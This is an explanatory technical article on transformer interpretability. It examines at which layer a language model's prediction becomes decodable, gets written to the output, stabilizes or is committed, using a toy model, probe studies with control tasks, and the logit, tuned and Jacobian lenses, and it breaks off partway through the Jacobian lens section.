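# Where in a transformer's depth a prediction becomes determined: decodability, output writing and commitment

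## How layers add up to a prediction, and what "determined" can mean

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Given the start of a sentence, it computes a score for every piece of text that could come next. It builds up these scores through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts what the layers before it produced. Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, and OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96.

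Researchers often ask at which layer the prediction is "made". The answer matters because a program could skip the last layers to save computation if they only carry along a settled result. Anyone who wants to read or alter a prediction before it appears also needs to know which layers to examine. Published answers disagree, partly because models differ and partly because "made" may refer to several events that can happen at different depths.

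### From tokens to scores

The pieces of text, called tokens, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Models split text in different ways, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer then adds to the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all previous layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021). Information added to the stream therefore stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

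Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write a layer of the usual modern design as

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$

where $h_l$ holds the residual vectors at all positions on entry to layer $l$, and Norm rescales each vector to a standard size before a block uses it.

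Attention moves information between positions. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. For a given position, each head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, forms a weighted sum of transformed copies of the vectors there, and adds the result to the stream at the given position. Information therefore only moves forward. The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the same position.

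After the last layer, $L$, the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one column per vocabulary token. The product is a list of scores called logits. Softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$z = \mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W_U, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A program picks either the most probable token or one sampled according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

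The unembedding applies at every position, so the model computes a prediction after each token of the prompt, but only the logits at the last position determine the prediction for the next token. With the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", that prediction depends on the final vector at "of", which starts out with no information about the Colosseum. Computation at earlier tokens can affect the prediction only if attention carries its results to the last position. A location in a transformer's computation therefore has two coordinates, layer and position. A result about the layers at the last position doesn't show how much of the computation happened at earlier tokens.

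Because blocks only add to the stream, the logits at the last position also split into a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum with one term for the starting vector, one for each attention head and one for each MLP block. Each term is that component's direct contribution to the logits. The final normalization divides the vector by a number that depends on the whole vector, so the split is exact only if we hold that number at the value it had in the run.

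For two candidate tokens A and B, researchers usually track the logit difference, $z_A - z_B$. Softmax divides both candidates by the same sum, so the logit difference equals the difference of their log-probabilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes the logit difference geometrically, as the projection of the residual vector onto a single direction, A's column of the unembedding minus B's. This is one direction out of thousands, so the vector can also hold a great deal of information that doesn't directly affect the choice between A and B.

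### Why "determined" needs a reference point

In one sense, the prediction is determined before layer 1 runs, because the weights are fixed and every operation is deterministic, so the prompt alone fixes the logits. Much of the variation that users see in replies to the same prompt comes from sampling tokens at random from the model's output probabilities. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to batching. A server processes requests in groups, and the size of the group changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the totals. The forward pass returns the same numbers whenever the batch of requests is identical.

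Some apparent evidence that a model decided early shows only that its computation is deterministic. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning and always takes the most probable token. If we stop it halfway and let it continue in the same way, it reaches the same answer as before. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, point out that this has to happen from every stopping point, because the continuation repeats a computation that has already run. They study time measured in generated tokens, but the same problem arises across layers. Rerunning layers 20 to 80 from the unaltered states at layer 20 always reproduces the final logits, whatever those states contain.

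So a claim about depth has content only if it specifies what someone reads from a layer, by what means, and against which alternatives.

A classifier's accuracy can depend heavily on which answer it is trained to identify. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) had the small open model Qwen3.5-4B reason in writing about puzzles with several candidate answers. They took the model's internal state just before the text first named a wrong candidate, using only points where the text had not yet named the right one. A small classifier trained on these states identified the candidate about to be named in 96.6% of cases. A classifier of the same design, trained on the same states to identify the eventual answer, was right in 22.1% of cases, compared with 18.6% for guessing. If the candidate about to be named had also been the eventual answer, a high score could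 have been mistaken for evidence that the model had already decided.

Which token a state favors also depends on the unembedding applied to it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" to a very early training checkpoint of Pythia-1B, an open model with public weights from many stages of its training. Applied to the final state, the checkpoint's own unembedding scores the incorrect "is" above "are", but the unembedding from the end of training reverses that order on the same state. The paper calls information "available" when a linear classifier can decode it from the state, and "natively expressed" when the model's own unembedding scores the right answer higher.

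The logits can contain information that is missing from the top choice. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give an example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. The correct label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The logit for class 0 is always 0, and the logit for class 1 is −2 when the label is 0 and −1 when the label is 1. The output is always class 0, so it is wrong half the time, but the label can be determined exactly from the logit for class 1.

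The test by He and colleagues compares only two alternatives, "are" and "is", so a state can pass it even when a third word outscores both. The test suits a question about grammar, but it does not establish what the model would output.

### Four events

The answer is *decodable* at a layer if a specified method can recover it from that layer's state on held-out examples more accurately than a control. The usual method is a probe, a small classifier trained on internal states.

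*Output writing* is a component's direct addition to the answer's logit, or to its logit difference from a named rival.

*Stabilization* is measured with a lens, a method that turns an intermediate state into scores over the vocabulary. The simplest lens applies the model's final normalization and unembedding directly to that state. The stabilization depth is the earliest layer at which the lens's top token matches the final prediction and keeps matching it at every later layer.

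*Commitment* is the point after which a stated set of interventions or alternative inputs no longer changes the output. An intervention here means editing or replacing an internal state during a run.

Authors use these words inconsistently, and "commit" is the most confusing. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) defines commitment as happening at the layer where the average rank of the model's final answer, among the options of a multiple-choice question, improves most. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 science questions, this was layer 18 of 32. Accuracy measured with a lens was 59% at that layer and 74% at the output, so the leading option changed on at least 15 questions after the model had supposedly committed. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) uses "commit layer" for what the definitions above call the stabilization depth. It averaged 9.2 across five trained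 models, and 39% of positions settled only at the final layer. Zhang and colleagues require that the model's preference between "yes" and "no" match its eventual answer by a set margin and not flip again before the answer becomes visible in the text. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) uses the term for an early decision that no later layer reverses, even when it is wrong, and tests for it partly by editing internal features during a run. Jacopin's sense is the closest to commitment as defined here, though the test's result still depends on which edits one tries.

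The top token can stay the same while the probability distribution changes. If the logit difference between the two leading tokens grows from 0.5 to 5, the leader's share of their joint probability rises from 62% to 99%. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), which also studies protein models, reports both how often a layer's top token matches the final one and the KL divergence between the layer's distribution and the final one, which is zero only when they are identical. Csordás and colleagues also report KL divergence, as well as the overlap between the top five tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, on a handful of math word problems, they found that the second half of the layers mostly refines the distribution for the current token.

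Some neurons change the output distribution but leave the predicted token the same. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B that write mainly to directions the unembedding nearly ignores. They lengthen the residual vector, so the final normalization divides by a larger number. This shrinks all the other contributions to the logits together and makes the model less confident.

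### A toy model with four layers

A very small model makes the events easier to distinguish. It has two candidate tokens, A and B, and two numbers, $u$ and $v$, describe its state at the last position. $u$ is the logit difference, A minus B, so a lens ranks A first when $u$ is positive and B first when it is negative. $v$ is a coordinate that has no effect on the unembedding's output. Both start at 0, and the model has no normalization. An earlier token holds a signal $s$, which is +1 if the prompt supports A and −1 if it supports B, and a veto flag $r$, which is 0 or 1.

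- Layer 1 adds $s$ to $v$.
- Layer 2 adds −1 to $u$, whatever the prompt.
- Layer 3 adds $3v$ to $u$.
- Layer 4 adds $-4r$ to $u$.

Layers 1 and 4 need attention because $s$ and $r$ are at another position. Layers 2 and 3 use only information already at the last position, so MLP blocks could implement them. The probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-u})$. With $s = +1$ and $r = 0$, the run goes as follows.

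| After layer | $v$ | $u$ | Probability of A | State of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | no trace of $s$ at the last position |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | $s$ is readable from $v$; a lens shows a tie |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 | $s$ is still readable; a lens puts B first |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | layer 3 has written A into the output; A leads |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | A still leads |

In every run $v$ equals $s$ from layer 1 on, so a probe could recover $s$ there without error. When $r$ is 0, $s$ equals the answer, so the answer is decodable two layers before anything writes it into the output. At layer 2, a probe and a lens applied to the same state would give opposite answers, even though both would be working correctly. The stabilization depth in this run is 3. The table does not show commitment, because testing for it requires at least one more run with something changed.

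Both the hidden coordinate and the early lean towards B are plausible. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, studied the 5% of directions that have the least effect on the logits. They gave models a random string of 64 tokens repeated once, which models normally copy almost perfectly. They then swapped the components along these directions between different strings over four consecutive layers. In Qwen3-8B this cut copying accuracy by up to 95%, while swapping along other directions that did similar damage to ordinary text prediction left copying largely intact. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Directions that barely show up in a lens evidently carry information that later layers use, as layer 3 uses $v$.

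Layer 2 corresponds to a bias towards common words. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used a trained lens and found that more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Across the models they examined, roughly 60–80% of the early top tokens were later replaced.

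The veto flag has done nothing so far. Its effect shows up in the values of $u$ for all four possible inputs:

| $s$ | $r$ | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 2 | A |
| +1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −2 | B |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −4 | B |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −8 | B |

When $s$ is +1, the last position holds the same state after layer 3 ($u = 2$, $v = 1$) whether or not the flag is set, yet the outputs differ. No probe of that state, however powerful, could predict the output, because the information about the flag is still at the earlier token. The full input therefore determines the output from the start, even though the last position's state after layer 3 does not.

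When $s$ is −1, B wins whatever the flag's value, and the flag only changes B's probability, which is 98.2% or 99.97%. In both runs B leads under a lens from layer 2 onwards, so the stabilization depth is 2, one layer earlier than in the run with $s = +1$ and $r = 0$. But B leads at layer 2 because that layer always favors B. The signal, which is the evidence for B, does not reach $u$ until layer 3.

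## When the answer becomes decodable

In the toy model, a probe can recover the signal $s$ from layer 1 on, two layers before the signal affects the output. Researchers look for gaps like this in real models by training a probe at every layer and plotting its accuracy against depth. They often treat the layer where accuracy rises as the layer where the answer "appears". That layer depends on both the model and the researcher's choice of label, token position, type of probe and number of training examples.

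### A layer-by-layer probe study

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) ran such a study on Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Their prompts were additions of two three-digit numbers. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, so the first token of the answer is the hundreds digit of the sum, which they used as the label. They built a set of 800 prompts, about half of which the model got wrong, and recorded the residual vector at the equals sign, the last position before the answer. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the prompts, then measured its accuracy on the remaining 30%.

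One of their probes was logistic regression, the most common kind. It has a weight vector $w_c$ for each possible label $c$ and picks the label with the highest score on the state $h_l$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; w_c^\top h_l$$

They trained the probe with two different labels. When the label was the digit the model went on to output, accuracy rose with depth and levelled off at about 92% in the last four or five layers. When the label was the correct digit, accuracy also passed 90%. The two labels differ on about half the prompts, so a probe that could recover only the model's output would score about 50% on the correct digit. States in the late layers therefore contain information about both digits.

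A probe might also have scored well by reading the two operands and adding them itself. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks (MLP probes) to recover the operands' digits at layer 5. These probes were 88–100% accurate, depending on the digit, yet probes for the sum became accurate only in much deeper layers. So the sum probes were not simply adding the operands. But each had only 560 training examples, and a larger probe with far more data could presumably learn to add. Sun and colleagues cautiously suggest that the probes may be refining partial, noisy information about the result.

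### What moves the curve

The toy model shows how much the label matters. Suppose its four inputs are equally likely. The output is A for one and B for the other three, so a probe that always guesses B is right 75% of the time. The table gives the best accuracy any probe of the last position could reach and the remaining uncertainty about the output, in bits.

| State at the last position | Accuracy for the signal $s$ | Accuracy for the output | Uncertainty about the output |
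|---|---|---|---|
| start | 50% | 75% | 0.81 bits |
| after layer 1, 2 or 3 | 100% | 75% | 0.50 bits |
| after layer 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |

The signal appears at layer 1 and the output at layer 4. Some of the progress also shows up in a score based on probabilities but not in accuracy. From layer 1 on, a probe could assign B a probability of 1 when $s$ is −1 and 1/2 when $s$ is +1, but its accuracy stays at 75% because no guess beats B in either case.

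Seemingly similar labels can become decodable at different depths in real models too. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) probed Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, at the last token of addition prompts. A probe that chose among sums in a narrow range, such as 500 to 509, was nearly perfect from layer 19. Probes for the individual digits of a three-digit sum levelled off only after about layer 28. Sums from 500 to 509 differ only in their last digit, so the first probe also had to recover a digit, but with the other two fixed. This easier task probably explains part of the gap. The measured depth also depends on the accuracy threshold. The sum probe's accuracy started to climb at layer 8, rose sharply around layer 16 and was nearly perfect from layer 19, so any of these could be reported as the layer where the sum appears.

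Probing a different token position can change the result just as much. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using multiple-choice science questions. At the line break after the last option, the winning option was decodable in the middle layers. In the answer prefix that follows, it was hard to decode until later layers, where probe accuracy rose sharply.

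In ordinary prompts, the first option is always labelled A, the second B and so on, so the winning option's position always matches its letter. Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters, without retraining the probes. At the line break, the probes still identified the winning option's position but no longer its letter. Close to the output, they identified its letter but not its position.

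An answer can't be decoded at any layer before the words that determine it have appeared in the text. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) used Greek sentences whose type becomes clear only partway through. Before that point, probes stayed at chance in every layer, and after it they beat chance from the early layers on.

A probe can also fail because it has the wrong form. Besides logistic regression, Sun and colleagues tried a linear probe that predicts the digit as a number, $w^\top h_l + b$, and rounds it. It did poorly at every layer. This probe works only if the digits lie in order along one direction, but in Gemma's deeper layers they form something closer to a circle. A probe that projects the state onto a plane and reads off the angle did about as well as the MLP probe, although it has only two weight vectors. Logistic regression is also linear, so a conclusion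 that linear probes fail would have depended on which one they used.

Large probes can memorize their training examples. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 MLP probes. Of these, 591 ranked the right answer in their top ten for at least 95% of the training examples, but only 165 of those 591 did so for at least half of the held-out examples.

With few examples, it is uncertain which layer is best. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a model's state to predict whether the program it was about to write would be correct, on 444 programming tasks. The researchers split the tasks at random 50 times and chose the best layer on the training part of each split. Layer 30 was best in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. Choosing the layer by its score on the test tasks would have inflated the reported accuracy.

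### Access rather than presence

Almost all of the information behind a rising decodability curve was already in the network before the curve rose. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) proved that different prompts lead to different final states at the last position, with probability one over the random initial weights. The theorem covers transformers in which attention uses only the current and earlier positions and every operation is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. It holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

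The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The paper rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final states. Random initialization therefore avoids the set with no volume with probability one, and the paper shows that training does not move the weights into it. Two prompts can still share a final state if, for instance, two tokens have identical starting vectors. The theorem also does not cover weights rounded to a few bits.

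The same argument applies to a network cut off after any layer, so the last position's state almost surely identifies the whole prompt from the first layer on. The toy model is an exception because it was built by hand so that its last position holds no trace of the veto flag until layer 4. In a trained model, attention gives every earlier token some positive weight, so a trace of the flag would almost surely reach the last position at the first layer, though it might be very faint. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-position states of 100,000 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end.

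An unrestricted reader could therefore identify the prompt from the layer-1 state, run its own copy of the model and report the output, so its accuracy would be 100% at every layer. The paper gives a working algorithm for identifying the prompt when the reader has access to the states at every position. The algorithm recovers the prompt from left to right, trying vocabulary tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state.

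Information theory leads to the same conclusion. Let $X$ be the prompt, $H_l$ the states at all positions after layer $l$, and $Z$ the label. Mutual information, $I(Z;H_l)$, measures how much knowing $H_l$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$. Each layer's states depend only on those of the layer before, and by the data-processing inequality, processing cannot add information:

$$I(Z;X) \ge I(Z;H_1) \ge \dots \ge I(Z;H_L)$$

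If no two prompts share a state, all these quantities are equal. Probe accuracy rises with depth because later layers rearrange the information into a form the probe can use.

Starting from this inequality, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if probing is meant to measure information, researchers should always use the strongest probe they can train. Any probe gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter one. But the true value is the same for the model's states as for the original sentence, so measuring it reveals nothing about the model. They concluded that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

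A claim about the depth at which an answer becomes decodable has to specify a class of decoders. Linear probes are the usual choice. A reasonable argument for them is that attention heads, MLP blocks and the unembedding all begin by multiplying the normalized state by a matrix, so a later block can pick up linearly decodable information in a single step. Lenses are another class, and they need no task labels. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), avoid a sharp cutoff on probe complexity by measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the states. This measure penalizes both errors and complicated probes. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on how complex a probe should be, and reports both linear and MLP probes.

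### Control tasks and selectivity

Even a restricted probe can score well by memorizing which label goes with each input. Testing on new examples doesn't always catch this, because the same words or names may occur in both the training and test sets.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure the problem. A control task gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can only learn the labels by identifying each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

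As an invented example, take 100 cities on five continents and ten differently worded prompts about each city's continent. We train a probe on eight of the wordings and test it on the other two. For the control task, we assign each city a random continent and train the same type of probe again. Suppose we get these results:

| Layer | Real continents | Random continents | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
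| 2 | 95% | 91% | 4 points |
| 20 | 97% | 58% | 39 points |

The probe's accuracy in decoding the continent is almost as high at layer 2 as at layer 20. But at layer 2 the probe learns randomly assigned continents nearly as well as real ones, so recognizing the city could explain most of its success. Recognizing the city explains much less at layer 20. Because selectivity is low at layer 2, this experiment doesn't show whether the state there contains information about continents. A stricter test would exclude some cities from training. Accuracy on their random labels would then fall to about 20%, and predicting their real continents would require something that cities on the same continent have in common.

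Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks, to label each word's part of speech. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Training on fewer sentences made probes more selective, presumably because general rules take fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary labels.

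The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

An untrained network is another baseline. In their study of how models learn to express what they encode, He and colleagues probed a model before training and still scored 0.86 to 0.89 on number tasks with two possible answers. The test pairs were new, but the individual numbers had appeared in the probe's training data, so the probe could learn a value for each number from its token. On these tasks, a high probe score on a trained model therefore does not show that the model compares the numbers.

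In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that control tasks are harder to design for properties of whole sentences. Researchers have to work out what a probe could exploit in each case. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from some positions succeed more often than those from others, so a probe could score well by recognizing the position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves this shortcut and removes every other cue. The real probes beat that control in all 50 cases, by 0.284 on average for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

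### Decodable answers behind wrong outputs

A probe can sometimes decode the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model "knew" the answer and failed to output it. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested how often this happens with prompts that pair several entities with tasks, add distracting text and then ask for one entity's task. With six pairs in the prompt, a random choice among the tasks is right 16.7% of the time. Early in training, at step 1,000, Pythia-1.4B got 330 of 400 prompts wrong, and a probe recovered the correct task in 75 of those cases (23%). At the end of training, the model got 272 wrong, and the probe recovered the correct task in 225 of them (83%).

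To see what this gap can mean, let $Z$ be the correct answer, $R$ the final state at the last position, $S$ the logits of the candidate answers and $\hat{Z}$ the candidate with the highest logit. $H(Z \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains once $R$ is known. Because the model computes $S$ from $R$ and $\hat{Z}$ from $S$,

$$H(Z \mid \hat{Z}) \ge H(Z \mid S) \ge H(Z \mid R)$$

The last two terms differ by $I(Z;R \mid S)$, the information about the answer that the state holds but the logits have lost. Comparing a probe with the model's output doesn't measure this, because the output is only the top candidate. If the state equals the label in the paper's two-class example, a probe of the state is right on every example the model gets wrong. But the second logit also reveals the label, so $H(Z \mid R)$ and $H(Z \mid S)$ are both 0, and no information is lost between the state and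 the logits. $H(Z \mid \hat{Z})$ is 1 bit, all of which is lost when the model picks the top candidate.

A fairer test is to train one decoder on the final states and another on the candidate logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for the fully trained Pythia-1.4B and found no detectable advantage for the states on the 193 test prompts that the model got wrong. But the test was weak. The decoders had 20 training examples for each of 25 candidate answers and were then tested on a differently worded prompt. The state decoder gave the correct answer for 14% of the 193 prompts and the logit decoder for 18%, both close to the rate for random guessing among the six tasks. This leaves open whether the final step loses information.

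A probe in a separate implementation, with its layer fixed in advance, recovered the answer on 95% of the errors made by the same fully trained model. Recovery rates therefore ranged from 14% to 95% across different layers, training sets and prompt wordings. During training, this probe's accuracy on all prompts rose from 26% to 97%, while the model's own accuracy reached only 61%. In the smallest models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, probes at a fixed middle layer never did clearly better than random guessing.

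A probe can also go out of date. During reinforcement learning on code, a probe trained on the original 7B model fell from 86% to 71% accuracy, but one retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 79%. A probe can therefore lose accuracy because the format of the information has changed, even if most of it is still easy to decode.

### What a rising accuracy curve supports

If probe accuracy rises across layers, the label becomes easier for that type of probe to recover at the probed position, provided the comparison uses held-out examples, a suitable control and the same type of probe throughout. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists comparing layers among the appropriate uses of probing. It warns against taking low accuracy as proof that a property is absent, since another probe might find it.

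The layer where the curve rises may not be where the model computed the answer. In the multiple-choice experiment, the winning option became decodable at the line break earlier than in the answer prefix, so the late rise in the prefix may reflect attention copying a finished result. A probe may also pick up words in the prompt instead of anything the model has computed. When Ravulapalli and Chadha used a task that describes the contents of boxes and then changes them, probes recovered the initial contents with 54–87% accuracy but the current contents with at most 29%.

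How abruptly an answer becomes decodable across layers can depend on how well the probe transfers between tasks. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's final answer became decodable abruptly at about layer 20 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but more gradually on the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond. The paper interprets the gradual rise as a sign of more genuine computation. But the GPQA probes were trained on MMLU, so part of the difference could come from poor transfer.

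Decodability also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Suppose we delete layer 3, the only layer in the toy model that copies the signal into the output. A probe would still recover $s$ perfectly at every layer, but the model would output B whatever the signal was. Evidence from trained models is mixed. Belinkov cites one study in which models tended to make predictions consistent with the properties that were easiest to extract, and another in which probes recovered properties that were useless for the model's training task. Changing the state and observing the output is a more direct test, and its results sometimes contradict those of probes.

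## Reading intermediate layers in the output vocabulary

A probe can only find the property that someone trained it to find. A lens scores every token in the vocabulary, so a researcher can look at which words come out on top without deciding in advance what to look for. Three lenses are in use. All of them end with the model's own normalization and unembedding, and they differ in how they first transform $h_l$, the state after layer $l$:

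$$\mathrm{lens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(T_l(h_l))\,W_U\big)$$

| Lens | $T_l(h_l)$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $h_l$ | What would the model predict if it skipped all the remaining layers? |
| Tuned lens | $A_l h_l + b_l$ | What will the model probably predict, judging by this state? |
| Jacobian lens | $J_l h_l$ | Which tokens does a state like this usually make more likely, now or later in the text? |

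A state can make "red" a likely output before it contains anything that the unembedding would turn into "red". The lenses then show "red" appearing at different layers, even if each correctly measures what it is designed to measure.

### Skipping the remaining layers

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The final state is the state after layer $l$ plus everything that later layers add:

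$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})$$

where $F_k$ is the addition made by layer $k$. The logit lens sets the sum to zero, so its readings follow a running total of what the layers have written so far.

The lens is not guaranteed to give sensible words. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer and still compute the same function, and the lens would then return nonsense. Residual connections make this less likely because they tend to keep the vector in the same coordinates unless training favors changing them. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favors many small changes to the vector over one big one.

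In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, the early readings were sometimes nonsense and sometimes shallow guesses of the right general kind, and they improved with depth. After the words "model with 175", for example, "million" ranked first at some layers, but the final prediction was a comma, and the actual next word was "billion". Another prompt said that when people say plasma they sometimes mean a state of matter, and then began "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the very last layers, even though the same phrase appeared earlier in the prompt. The post suggests that the model retrieves the word only at the end. The lens can't confirm this, because the word could have reached the last position earlier in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode.

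The logit lens works much less well on other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows a passage on which it produced nothing interpretable in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 of 32. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. Treating the top token as the model's current prediction would imply that these models often predict a repeat of the input token through most of their layers.

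One cause is that intermediate layers use different coordinates from the final layer, whose output the unembedding is trained to decode. Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance of the state's components in Pythia 12B drifts steadily with depth and often changes sharply at the final layer. A few components also have very large values at some layers but not others, which can distort the scores of every token.

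Zero is also a poor estimate of what the later layers add. In the toy model, layer 2 adds −1 to $u$ whatever the prompt, and a logit lens applied after layer 1 leaves out this constant shift. In a real model, such shifts favor some tokens over others. Belrose and colleagues measured this effect by averaging the lens's distribution and the final distribution over many positions and computing the KL divergence between the two averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits for most layers. By comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

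A bias this large can distort claims about depth. If the lens favors a token at every early layer and that token is the final prediction, the prediction will seem to have been made early. Equally strong evidence for a token that the lens disfavors will seem to develop late.

### Training a translation for each layer

The tuned lens is meant to correct both problems. The matrix $A_l$ converts the state to the coordinates of the final layer, and the constant vector $b_l$ stands in for what the later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues freeze the model and choose $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimize the expected divergence from the model's own final distribution:

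$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_l^{\text{tuned}})\big]$$

Training starts from the logit lens, with $A_l$ set to the identity matrix and $b_l$ to zero, and takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The target is the model's output, including its mistakes. Unlike a probe trained on the correct answers, the lens therefore can't reduce its loss by learning facts about the text that the model doesn't use.

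The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better at every depth. A lens trained for one layer usually worked on neighboring layers with only a modest drop in performance, and lenses trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it. Belrose and colleagues also looked for the directions in the state that most affect the lens's output. Erasing these directions from the model's states tended to have a disproportionately large effect on its predictions, so the lens seems to rely on much of the same information as the model.

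However, the training objective rewards a tuned lens for predicting what later layers will do. An affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) can't separate all states from one another. For states it can't separate, its best output is close to the average of their final distributions, which reflects what the remaining layers usually do with such states. A tuned lens can therefore show an answer that the model has not yet computed but usually computes in later layers.

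In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's forecast may hardly depend on the prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over roughly the first third of the model's depth, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and nearly all of the difference from the logit lens came from the constant $b_l$. Removing the constant made the two lenses' readings almost the same. Such a constant favors common words whatever the prompt, so it could explain some of the early lean towards frequent tokens that Gupta and colleagues found with a trained lens in Pythia-6.9B.

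### Following a small change to the output

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It depends on how the output responds when the state changes a little. Suppose we add a small vector to the state at layer $l$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final states at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. For small changes the relationship is linear, and the Jacobian is the matrix that describes it. The lens uses the average of these matrices:

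$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

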